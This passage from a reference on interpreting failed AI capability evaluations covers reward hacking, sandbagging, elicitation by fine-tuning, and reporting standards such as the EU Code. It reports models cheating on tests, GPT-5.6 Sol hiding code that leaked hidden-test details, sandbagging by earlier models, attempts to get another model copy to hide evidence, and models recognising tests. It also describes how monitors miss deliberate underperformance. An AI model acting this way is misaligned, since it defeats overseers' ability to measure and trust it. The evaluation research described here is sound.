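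Lawsen's objections also do not explain much of the evidence from the other puzzles. The checkers puzzle needs only (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves with *n* checkers of each colour, or 120 moves for *n* = 10, so output limits cannot explain failures there. In the blocks puzzle, the prompt specified the shortest solution, but the scorer accepted any valid one. The models may therefore have attempted a harder problem than necessary, but nobody in the exchange tested how much this affected the results.

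The experiment supports a narrower claim than the original, which is that these reasoning models, without tools, could not reliably write out long exact solutions, even when the solutions fitted easily within the limit. It doesn't show that the models couldn't solve the puzzles some other way. It also shows very little about agents, since an agent with a command line could run the program that Lawsen's models wrote and obtain all 32,767 moves.

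### When a correction credits too much

Most of these corrections raise a score or excuse a failure, so evaluators who look only for such corrections may conclude that a model has a capability it lacks. For example, the shop's evaluators might decide that the hidden tests are too strict and relax them. If the relaxed tests no longer check what happens when two payment requests arrive together, the agent's repair can pass without fixing anything. The evaluators can guard against this by running the relaxed tests on the original faulty code, which should still fail.

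An agent can also get credit through a shortcut that the evaluators did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks for such shortcuts. They treated a score as misleading only if the test made a shortcut available, the run's result depended on it, and the scorer gave credit for that result. An agent that opened a file of answers but did not use it was not counted. They then measured the inflation as

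*G* = *S*(with the shortcut) − *S*(without it)

on a scale from 0 to 1. Like a rerun after a repair, this compares two scores and does not rely on a reader's label alone. In the five cases with a suitable comparison, *G* ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. The highest value came from a scorer that gave full marks to an empty submission. In another case, the task was to work out from data which variables caused which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before effects, and a method that exploited this order scored 0.639 instead of 0.018.

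These five cases show how large the inflation can be, but not how common it is, partly because Shao and colleagues selected some of their groups of transcripts for looking suspicious. Their detector, a language model with a fixed prompt, missed 9 of 38 cases that people had identified by hand in one sample, so a model reading transcripts can still miss shortcuts.

METR checks for reward hacking in every time-horizon evaluation, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It runs each task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual reading. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers removed successes that came from reward hacking.

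The scoring rule mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimates of 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours differed only in how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The transcripts showed what the model had done, but not whether it could have finished the task without cheating.

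Closing the shortcut and running the agent again is a better way to answer that question. METR believes that scaffold prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might also produce more honest attempts. If the agent then succeeds, evaluators can credit it without choosing among three scoring rules, and if it fails, they can examine the failure like any other.

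### Where readers disagree

Careful readers can reach different conclusions about the same failure. Kirgis and colleagues found 25 faulty tasks among the 50 in τ-Bench Airline, and a team at Amazon that had checked the tasks independently found 24. But the two teams agreed on only 41 of the 50 tasks (82%), and random guessing would have produced about 50% agreement. Both teams marked 20 tasks as faulty, and only one team marked another nine.

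The language models were less reliable. GPT-5 marked 35 tasks as faulty and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 33. By the researchers' manual check, about a third of the tasks GPT-5 marked were sound. An evaluator who excluded every task GPT-5 marked would therefore have discarded some genuine failures along with the spurious ones.

Reviewers agree more often when the question is simpler. In Kang and colleagues' study, a language model had to decide whether a summary declared a goal impossible. Two of the researchers checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with each other 92% of the time. Readers can tell what a summary states from the text, but to decide whether a task is faulty, they have to judge what a reasonable agent should have done.

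The model's written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of why it acted. Shojaee and colleagues cite earlier research that found discrepancies between models' reasoning and their final answers. A model may write a plausible explanation that has little to do with why it acted. Some models write almost no explanation; in the UK AI Security Institute's study, more than 75% of one model's comments were empty. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI avoids training its models on how their reasoning looks, because such training could teach them to conceal their intentions. Even so, the incidents OpenAI reported to METR for GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to have another copy of the model hide evidence of misbehaviour.

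Commands, error messages and changed files are stronger evidence than the model's explanations, but they record only what the agent tried. If the shop's agent never considers that two requests might overlap, readers cannot tell from the transcript whether one more hint would have been enough for it to succeed. They also cannot tell whether the model made an ordinary-looking mistake on purpose.

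## Whether the model may be holding back

OpenAI defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance when a strong result would conflict with some objective, as it might if a high score led the developer to block the model's release. Sandbagging therefore depends on how the score will be used, whereas a broken tool or a low token limit hinders an agent regardless.

The usual remedies help only if the model is trying to succeed. If the shop's agent is leaving the fault in place on purpose, its success-rate curve may level off far below what the model could achieve. A positive control doesn't rule this out, because it shows that another model can pass but gives no evidence about whether this one is trying.

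Let *h* be the probability that a model with the capability would hold back in a given test, and *d*₀ the probability that it would pass if it tried. If a model that holds back always fails, the detection probability is

*d* = (1 − *h*) × *d*₀

Better scaffolds and larger budgets raise only *d*₀. Even if they raised it to 1, the probability that a failing model has the capability would still be *ph* / (1 − *p* + *ph*), where *p* is again the probability before the test.

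| Probability before the test | Lowest possible after a failure, *h* = 0.1% | *h* = 1% | *h* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

To get below these figures, evaluators need either evidence that *h* is small or a method that works even on a model that is holding back.

### Fine-tuning as elicitation

Fine-tuning is the main candidate for such a method because it changes the model itself, not just its instructions or tools. In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators collect demonstrations (tasks paired with good answers), and training adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely. A model that holds back gives worse answers than the demonstrations, so training works directly against the underperformance. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the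 higher-scoring ones more likely.

Training can bring out a skill the model was holding back, but it can also teach a new one. The amount of training data helps to tell which happened. If the shop's agent fails every time, then succeeds in most runs after training on a single worked repair to some other program, the model must already have had nearly all of the skill, because one example cannot teach a model to program.

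To test how reliably this works, researchers need models with a hidden skill they can measure. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password, and compared the resulting scores with the models' scores when the password was included.

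For programming and mathematics problems, which have long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information. Demonstrations from one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

Recovery was incomplete or failed in several cases:

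- When the demonstrations came from a weaker model and were often wrong, performance stayed well below the password level, however many there were. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens conclusions from tests such as Anthropic's of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.
- On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate them well.
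- Training on a subject in which the model had never hidden its skill was not very effective.
- Reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill in programming, but did much worse in mathematics when the model started from very poor answers.

One of the methods the researchers used explains the last failure. In each round, the model answered 640 problems, and they trained it on the 64 best answers. If all 640 answers are wrong, the "best" 64 are a random selection, and the training has no correct answers to reinforce.

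### Later tests on artificial cases

Researchers have since repeated the exercise with other models and methods. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) also found that fine-tuning recovered hidden capabilities. Activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity while it runs, failed to recover them.

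Le and colleagues propose a different adjustment, which sets one component of that activity to roughly the value it has when a model answers honestly. On eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between the sandbagged and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. Accuracy stayed at the sandbagged level until the adjustment crossed a threshold, so a researcher who stopped just short of it would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that nothing was hidden. The right adjustment also depended on whether the underperformance came from a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and evaluators of a real model would not know which of these applied, if any.

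*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested elicitation on larger models, all built from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every underperforming model. Training on other tasks did not, nor did training the model not to refuse. Evaluators often receive a version of a model with reduced refusals, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did for GPT-5.5. This removes one known cause of failure, but the paper's results suggest that it may not remove sandbagging.

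The same training sometimes also improved models that had not been holding back, so a higher score after training is weak evidence of sandbagging. This matters less for a claim that a model lacks a capability, because evaluators then need only the score after training, and slightly overestimating the model is safer than underestimating it.

These results come from artificial cases, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals. Greenblatt and colleagues add that real hidden skills may depend on context in more complicated ways than password-locked skills do. In their experiments, small models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it later. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues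 that a method's success on an easily unlocked model is due more to the weak lock than to the method.

Unlike evaluators, researchers can also enter the password and see the full score, so they know when they have recovered everything. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knew the password would not need elicitation. For an evaluator without the password, a score that stops rising after fine-tuning could be the model's true limit or the limit of the training.

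Most of these tests also used questions with clear correct answers, not long agent runs. The shop's evaluators could demonstrate a repair, because human engineers can make one. For an attack that nobody has carried out, there may be no demonstration to copy, and if the agent never succeeds, reinforcement learning has no success to reward. Redwood Research similarly says that imitating people could lower performance on tasks that models do best in ways no human would. Fine-tuning is therefore least dependable for capabilities that most exceed what people can do.

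### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

Evaluators can test for sandbagging, rather than try to undo it, by giving a model a reason to underperform and seeing whether it does. Apollo Research did this with GPT-5.5 before the model's release in April 2026. Apollo created situations in which the model understood that a high score might block its deployment or trigger unlearning, which is training to remove a skill.

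OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.5 system card that the model scored 100% on two versions of a question-answering test, both with and without an incentive to underperform. On a third test, where the incentive was to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model in Apollo's evaluations that did not deliberately underperform on any of these tasks.

Earlier models had sandbagged in evaluations. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 sandbagging to avoid losing capabilities, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal, and notes that goals in the system prompt significantly influenced its deceptive behaviour. Apollo's list of findings, *Scheming research*, also records evidence of sandbagging by a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These cases show that models can sandbag without being built to. They also make GPT-5.5's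 result more informative, because tests of this kind had detected sandbagging in other models.

The model's written reasoning complicates the result. On the third test, 52% of the answers given under the incentive came with moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with 0% without the incentive. In some, it explicitly called the situation a sandbagging or deception test. Across all of Apollo's samples, 22.1% had such signs.

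GPT-5.5 may therefore have answered well because it recognised what Apollo was looking for. But if both percentages cover the same answers, the recognition it expressed in writing cannot explain the whole result. Only 0.4% of the answers were wrong, so even if all the errors fell among the 48% of answers that showed no such recognition, the model would still have been right on about 99.2% of those. The model may still have recognised the test in those answers without writing so.

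The result supports the claim that these incentives did not make GPT-5.5 hide knowledge on these questions. It is weaker evidence about an hours-long hacking test, where nobody knows the right score in advance, and it cannot rule out that the model failed any particular task there on purpose. The detailed figures come from OpenAI's account of Apollo Research's work. Apollo's own list gives only the overall conclusion that it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm from scheming than with the comparison models.

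### Whether sandbagging occurs unprompted

Apollo's scenarios gave the model a motive to hold back, whereas ordinary capability tests usually don't mention one. UK AISI wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that models can sandbag when instructed to, but that researchers had not yet detected them doing so unprompted during evaluations. The institute's blog lists no newer edition of the report up to 26 October 2026.

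The institute had an automated monitor read more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests. It found no case of a model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose, though in a few cases models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. An earlier update from UK AISI on its sandbagging research also mentions soft refusals, which lower a score without any sign of a strategy.

By the formula for repeated failures, finding no sandbagging in 2,700 transcripts puts its rate below about 0.11% with 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the runs were sampled at random and that the monitor misses nothing. UK AISI claims neither, and acknowledges that models may be sandbagging in ways its monitors cannot detect. Its detection methods became less accurate when it tested them on a larger model that it had told to underperform on an agent task, possibly because deliberate errors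 are hard for such monitors to distinguish from accidental ones. The bound also applies to the average rate across many models and tasks, so the rate on a particular kind of dangerous-capability test could be higher.

### A minor cause, on evidence that is getting weaker

On present evidence, sandbagging probably causes few failed evaluations. Researchers have repeatedly traced failures to broken tasks, small budgets, refusals and early stopping, but have not yet traced one to unprompted sandbagging. Models also do well on tests where appearing weak might benefit them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of UK AISI's expert-level narrow cyber tasks within five attempts, which is hard to explain if the model generally hides dangerous skills. The shop's evaluators should therefore check their hidden tests and token limit long before they suspect the model of deliberately leaving the fault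 in place.

But most of this evidence is that evaluators found no signs of holding back, which means less if models leave fewer signs. The formula for a failed test also applies to a search for sandbagging that finds nothing. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is holding back. If their check would catch 80% of such models, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 2%. If it would catch 10%, the probability falls only to about 9%.

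Models seem to be recognising tests more often. Apollo saw signs of this in 11.7% of samples from a pre-release version of GPT-5.3 Codex, 17.3% from a pre-release version of GPT-5.4, and 22.1% from GPT-5.5. In May 2026, it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had yet observed. These rates include only what models write down, so part of the rise could come from models reasoning more openly. Apollo Research (2026) nevertheless argues that evaluation awareness undermines the evidence evaluations provide, and expects this awareness to become harder to detect as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment when METR tested it. METR wrote afterwards that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

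A model that suspects it is being tested may try harder rather than underperform. Still, if a model recognises tests more often than models did in 2025, evaluators cannot give a transcript with no signs of sandbagging as much weight as they did then. Fine-tuning depends less on visible signs, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers, for now, fine-tune models on demonstrations of the test task to remove any sandbagging. Outside evaluators often cannot do this. UK AISI, for example, says it often has no access to fine-tuning for the models it tests.

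## What an evaluation report should state

An agent can score zero after a month of careful elicitation or after an afternoon with a basic prompt, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. Governments, developers and researchers have published several standards for what evaluators should do and report. All of them contain rules that affect how strongly a failure supports the conclusion that the model lacks the capability, though none deals only with failures.

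### The claim and the setup

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that evaluators state which claim they want the test to support, because the right setup depends on it:

- To estimate what a model can do, they should use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use.
- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for all of them.
- To test safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack by the adversary in question, within a stated budget.

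The report should describe the tasks, the model and its reasoning setting, the tools, the harness and any active safeguards. It should give the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost. OpenAI also expects evaluators to explain how they looked for refusals, broken tasks, sandbagging and similar problems, and how confirmed cases changed the score. For example, if two of ten runs ended in refusals, the report should give that number and state whether those runs count as failures.

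OpenAI's most important rule for negative results is that evaluators should call a result a lower bound if performance is still improving after they have pushed elicitation as far as they feasibly can. Suppose the shop's evaluators raise the token limit from 2 million to 20 million and then to 40 million. The agent never completes the repair, but the share of hidden tests that its code passes rises from 20% to 35% to 50%. The report should then present the failure as a result for budgets up to 40 million tokens, not as the model's limit. OpenAI does not define how small a gain must be before performance counts as having levelled off, so evaluators have to state their own threshold. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but this rule makes it harder to claim a reassuring result.

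### Practice tasks and discarded settings

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) published its best-practice document in July 2026. It recommends dividing the test items into three sets that do not overlap:

- An exploratory set of about two to five items, for trying things out by hand.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for improving prompts and settings.
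- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which evaluators leave untouched until the final measurement.

These proportions can leave too few items to support a claim about failure. Suppose the shop's evaluators collect 40 similar faults, explore with 2, tune on 30 and keep 8. If the agent tries each of the 8 once and fails every time, the 95% upper bound on its average success rate for such faults is 31%, assuming the 8 are a random sample. Keeping 20 would lower the bound to 14% but leave only 18 faults for tuning. NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of items usually matters more than the percentage.

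NAAIMES also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. Researchers following the UK AISI protocol, the institute's internal checklist, establish a baseline, run a pilot study and fix egregious failures. They also report elicitation experiments that brought no improvement as well as those that did, partly so that colleagues don't repeat the same work. Readers of a negative result need this information to help them judge the detection probability. If the shop's evaluators report that a debugger, a summary of earlier steps and three new prompts all made no difference, readers learn much more than if the evaluators say only that they made reasonable efforts.

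The NAAIMES document does not cover agent evaluations or how to interpret results, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. It therefore gives no guidance on what ten failures by an agent would show. For agents, it refers readers to other documents, including METR's example protocol and AI 800-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

NIST AI 800-2 covers both language models and agents, and one of its three parts is about analysing and reporting results. NIST announced it as an initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. No final version appears to have replaced the draft, which NAAIMES still linked to in July.

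In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton argued that accuracy is not enough as an objective and that NIST should give more weight to reliability. Reliability also matters when interpreting failures, because an average score of 10% could come from an agent that always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, or from one that solves every task in a tenth of its runs. Repeated attempts would give the second agent a good chance on any task, but would not help the first agent with the tasks it never solves. A report should therefore give results for each task as well as the average.

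### How much elicitation the EU Code requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, has the most demanding rules on elicitation. In Appendix 3, developers that sign the Code commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Their methods must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. At a minimum, their elicitation must match:

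- the abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study
- the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools

The Code also gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. Under the Code, evaluation teams should have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the score, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures.

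Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as another model that has already met the Code's conditions, or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the developer must take the added uncertainty into account.

A claim about a particular kind of user needs testing that matches the abilities of likely misusers. But Appendix 3 does not explain how to demonstrate that match, or how to word a conclusion from a failed test. A developer could do everything it requires and still write "the model cannot do this" when "our best setup failed" would be more accurate.

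### Which rules are binding

Only the EU Code is directly connected to binding law. The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and signing the Code is one way to meet them. Providers may also demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later.

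| Document | Status | Who should follow it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's playbook | A developer's recommendations | Outside evaluators, voluntarily |
| UK AISI's protocol | Internal practice | The institute's own researchers |
| NAAIMES's best practice | Voluntary guidance | Outside evaluators |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft of voluntary guidance | Organisations that evaluate AI |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | A voluntary way to comply with binding law | Signatories that provide models with systemic risk |

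The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the safety and security chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. A university group that tests another organisation's model and publishes a failure is not one of these providers.

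### How published evaluations measure up

*Frontier Lag* (2026) examines how far academic evaluations fall behind the models available at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers, most of them from 2022 to early 2026, that tested named language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They used a language model to extract the details and checked some of its judgements against their own on a sample.

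They measured the distance on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper,

gap = ECI(best model publicly available at the time of the test) − ECI(best model in the paper)

If researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 142, when the best available model was GPT-5, which scores 150, the gap would be 8 points. Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate this gap for 12,668 papers. The median was 10.45 points, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year.

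The estimated size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Most papers do not give the date of their tests, so the researchers usually assumed 180 days before publication. The median fell to 3.83 points if they assumed a delay of a year, and rose to 14.84 if they assumed no delay. It was 3.52 in the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with an ECI score, but papers that give dates may differ from the others, so this figure may not hold for all papers. The median stayed above zero under every assumption, so the existence of a gap is much more certain than its size.

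Gringras and Salahshoor use the term "publication elicitation gap" for a broader problem that includes outdated models, the choice of a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was available, and missing details about the setup. The ECI figure measures only the choice of model, so a paper that tested the best available model with one badly worded prompt would have an ECI gap of zero.

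A separate analysis covered how 4,766 papers with machine-readable full text reported the setup. The table shows what share of papers gave each detail, counting only the papers to which that detail applied.

| Detail | Share of papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the tests | 18.4% |
| Use of tools | 5.6% |
| All applicable details of the configuration | 1.2% |

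Despite these omissions, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. If a paper reports that AI cannot calculate refunds but omits whether the model had a calculator, readers cannot tell which kind of failure it found.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not find that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, although they had predicted it. The gap was 0.29 points smaller for papers with negative conclusions (95% confidence interval, 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger). They did not repeat the tests with newer models, so their study does not show how many of the reported failures would now be successes.

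Most of these papers are not about dangerous capabilities. Developers report their own tests of dangerous capabilities in system cards, also called model reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what model reports should include about benchmark tests of chemical and biological risks. Reed, who had worked on the standard, then applied it with two co-authors (2025) to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

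*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that each of three model reports included useful details that the other two lacked. All three were weak on examples of the test material and on detailed lists of elicitation conditions. They were among the most detailed reports available, so typical ones probably contained less. Reporting may have improved since, because the three reports date from spring 2025, before the EU duties took effect and before OpenAI and NAAIMES published their recommendations.

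The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with the EU Code's elicitation rules. It lists some relevant practices, such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores that count the best of five attempts. These entries show which methods a developer reported using, but not whether it used them well enough to match a capable attacker.

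### A ladder of claims

The ranking below covers the conclusions that a failure can support. It is this reference's own, since the standards do not rank them, and it combines the standards' requirements with the evidence on scaffolds, budgets, transcripts and sandbagging. Each conclusion requires its own evidence as well as the evidence for all the conclusions above it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
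|---|---|
| 1. This agent failed in these runs. | A full description of the setup, a record of every run including any that the evaluators excluded, and correct scoring |
| 2. This model fails under this setup and budget. | Enough independent runs to limit the plausible success rate, a reference solution that passes, and a check for faults and refusals |
| 3. No setup that a named kind of user could build is likely to succeed. | A description of the user, elicitation and a budget that at least match theirs, scaffolds of different designs, a positive control, evidence about sandbagging, and a margin for missed improvements |
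| 4. The model cannot do it. | An argument that covers every setup, including those that nobody has tried |

The evidence required grows quickly as claims get broader, because broader claims cover more runs that nobody has observed. A claim about one setup is a prediction about further runs of the same agent, while a claim about what a named kind of user could do is a prediction about agents that nobody has built yet. To support the second kind of claim, evaluators have to estimate how well their own search for agent setups represents what that user could do.

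The report should describe the user in specific terms. The EU Code does this well in its rules on protecting models from theft, which describe outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation and already have major infrastructure for attacks but no access to the target. Evaluators could describe likely misusers in the same way. A phrase like "a low-skilled attacker" leaves readers to guess how much time, money and help the evaluators had in mind.

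Testing alone cannot show that a model would fail at a task in every setup. That claim may still be reasonable for a very small model, but mainly because the model was unlikely to have the capability in the first place, and the report should explain why. For the most advanced models, evaluators can usually defend only a claim about what a specified kind of user could get the model to do.

### The shop result as a report paragraph

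At the first level, the shop's evaluators could report their ten failures like this:

> Model M (version 1.2, medium reasoning effort) failed in all ten runs to fix a bug that made an online shop charge some customers twice. The prompt described the double charge but not its cause. The scaffold gave the agent a command line and a file editor, kept the full history and allowed 2 million tokens per run. A run counted as a success only if the code passed every hidden test. The evaluators excluded no runs. All ten runs reached the token limit during the 28th step.

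To make a claim about the setup, they need to check the test as well as describe it. Suppose they find that a human engineer's repair passes the hidden tests, that the original faulty code fails them, and that the transcripts contain no refusals or tool errors. They could then add:

> The agent failed all ten runs with this model, prompt, scaffold and token limit, but its success rate could still be as high as 26% per run (95% upper bound, assuming independent runs). The hidden tests fail on the original code and pass with an engineer's repair. The evaluators read all ten transcripts and found no refusals or tool errors. They did not test a higher token limit, another scaffold or help from a person, so the result does not rule out success with any of these.

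The agent's success rate could still be 26%, so "fails" here can mean only that it fails in most runs. The evaluators need more runs to claim that it almost always fails.

Suppose they now want to claim that a software engineer at a small company, with $500 and a week to spend, could not get the repair from this model. They would still need:

- runs with a much higher token limit, and enough attempts to match what the engineer could buy for $500
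- the developer's recommended settings, and at least one scaffold of a different design, preferably from another team
- similar faults on which to tune the prompts and scaffolds, and others to hold back for the final test
- a positive control, such as another model that makes the repair in the same scaffold
- runs in which an engineer watches the agent and corrects its course, since the user in the claim could do the same
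- fine-tuning on good repairs, if the engineer could do this too or if the evaluators suspect sandbagging
- a record of the methods that did not help, and a declaration like METR's that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically
- a margin for improvements they may have missed, and a date by which they will repeat the test

If any of these is missing, the evaluators can still publish the result, but they should state the narrower claim.

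### What stronger claims cost

Computing costs rise quickly with the number of setups and runs. At UK AISI's average of about $10 per cyber run, five runs on each of the 71 tasks in its narrow suite would cost about $3,550. A hundred runs on each task in four different scaffolds would cost about $284,000. Evaluators can save money by running every task a few times and keeping large samples for the tasks that a decision depends on.

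These figures leave out the time engineers spend building and debugging each scaffold and reading transcripts. Reading 30 failed runs of 10,000 words each, at 250 words a minute, takes 20 hours. NAAIMES notes that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and leaves open which of its recommendations they should follow first. When an agent fails, evaluators should confirm that the scorer is correct and the task is solvable before doing more runs.

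Outside evaluators also depend on what the developer lets them do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get days rather than weeks. For example, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

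Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the output, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model.

Evaluators who lack time or access should report that limitation next to the result, because it limits the claim they can make. For example, black-box access can support a claim about one setup, but not a claim about users who can fine-tune the model, as anyone can once a developer has published the weights.

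Wider access also has drawbacks for developers. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and staff have to supervise the work, which may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably reduce these risks, for instance with interfaces that let evaluators use some deeper methods without having access to the weights. They acknowledge that some of these tools are still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably on a large scale.

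Some details are too dangerous to publish. If an agent almost completed an attack, a full description of the prompts and tools could help someone else finish it. For tests of biological risks, the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends giving one example question with hazardous details removed, such as the name of a virus. It also recommends describing the methods in full when the benchmark is already public.

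Disclosing the number of runs, the token limit and the number of refusals is rarely dangerous, so security is seldom a good reason to leave them out. If other details are too sensitive to publish, the developer can still let outsiders check them. The EU Code mentions securely giving the EU's AI Office the evaluation data, code and elicitation techniques as one way to show that results are reproducible. The public report can then state what the developer withheld and who has seen it.

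### When a cheap standard test is enough

Evaluators do not need the strongest possible setup for every purpose. If they only want to know which of two models is better at repairing software, they can give both the same tasks, scaffold and budget. Suppose each model's score falls short of its best possible score by some amount because the setup is basic:

score(A) − score(B) = [best(A) − best(B)] − [shortfall(A) − shortfall(B)]

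If the setup lowers both models' scores by the same amount, the difference between the scores is correct even though both scores are too low. For example, models that could reach 70% and 60% might score 45% and 35%. The test would still show the 10-point difference, and it would take a fraction of the work needed to find the best setup for each model.

A standard test also lets evaluators follow progress over time, as long as the test stays the same. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new evaluation software, it retested models with the new setup so that it would not mistake a change in the test for a change in the models. OpenAI cites this as an example of good practice.

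Comparing models can also support some safety decisions. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a relative assessment, in which a developer checks whether a new model scores consistently below one already judged safe enough to release. If it does, the developer may not need more expensive tests, such as having novices attempt a simulated attack with and without the model's help. The EU Code also allows a model to count as similarly safe or safer if it scores no higher than a reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks and the developer has no other reason to expect greater risk.

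The shortcut fails if the test understates the new model's capability more than the old model's, as METR's basic scaffold did with o1-preview. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a safety margin and a check for known differences between the models, such as a new architecture.

Evaluators can reduce the risk further by choosing a small set of standard scaffolds in advance, running every model in all of them and comparing each model's best result. OpenAI accepts this approach for controlled comparisons. Using three scaffolds costs about three times as much as a single standard test but avoids building a special scaffold for every model. If a new model works in an unfamiliar way, as o1-preview did, or comes close to the reference model's score, the developer should test it with stronger elicitation before relying on the comparison.
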